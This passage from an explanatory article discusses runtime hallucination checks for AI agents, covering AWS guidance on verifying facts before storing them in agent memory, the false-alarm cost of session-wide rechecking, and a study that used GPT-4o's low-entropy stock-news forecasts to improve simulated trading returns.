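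AWS's guidance focuses on agents that store information for later use. If an agent saves an invented fact, other agents may retrieve it and treat it as evidence. The invented fact then acts as a false document, and Han and colleagues found that false documents can make models confidently wrong. AWS therefore advises checking each statement before storing it and recording the evidence for it. However, a grounding check tests only faithfulness to the reference text, so a false statement will pass if that text supports it.

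When a check finds a hallucination, AWS recommends marking everything the agent stored in that session for rechecking, so a single false alarm sends the whole session for rechecking. Suppose an agent stores 20 true statements and the check wrongly flags 15% of true statements, independently of one another. At least one false alarm will occur in 96% of such sessions. Even if the check wrongly flags only 1% of true statements, 18% of sessions will have a false alarm. AWS gives no error rates for its grounding check in this guidance, so a customer would have to measure them before deciding whether the rule is practical.

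### Evidence from stock forecasts

Finding out whether a runtime check helps requires comparing outcomes with and without it. Correa and de Matos ran their test on a curated set of questions instead of live traffic, and AWS's guidance describes a procedure without reporting its effects. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, come closer to measuring a practical outcome by testing whether low-entropy stock forecasts would have earned more money.

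In one study, GPT-4o judged whether news about a company was good or bad for its share price, with A and B as the only permitted answers. Confidence was the distance between the probability of A and 0.5, so the greater the confidence, the lower the entropy. In a test on 100,000 news items, the most confident forecasts matched the direction of the share price that day about 64.5% of the time. The least confident were right about half the time.

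Chen and colleagues then simulated buying shares with good overnight news and betting against those with bad news. Each month they reset the confidence threshold using only past results, and the threshold removed 18% of the news items on average. The simulation began in October 2023, after GPT-4o's training data ended, so that the model couldn't have been trained on the outcomes. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average return divided by its volatility.

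| Forecasts used | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 4.24 |
| Low entropy | 50% | 5.15 |
| High entropy | −10% | −0.39 |
| High stated confidence | 41% | 3.71 |

The improvement from 4.24 to 5.15 was statistically significant, while the Sharpe ratio for high-entropy forecasts did not differ significantly from zero. Selecting by GPT-4o's stated confidence didn't help. The model tended to state higher confidence after answering "good", even when the underlying probabilities were the same. Del and colleagues found stated confidence useful, but they tested reasoning models on questions with known answers, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

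Chen and colleagues also found that tiny differences between probabilities near 1, such as 0.99 and 0.999, were informative. Sampling would almost never detect this difference, because ten samples would all agree about 90% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second. The method therefore depends on log probabilities, which Chen and colleagues describe as available from most models at no extra cost, though this is no longer true of GPT-6 Astra.

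The returns are simulated, and Chen and colleagues doubt that investors could easily earn them. Most of the profit came from betting against small companies whose shares are hard to trade. The comparison between low-entropy and high-entropy forecasts is more useful than the size of the returns, because both groups came from the same model and trading rule. But each forecast was a choice between two answers, so differences in wording couldn't inflate entropy. A customer-service assistant writes free text, and a test of its threshold would also have to count the customers wrongly refused an answer.
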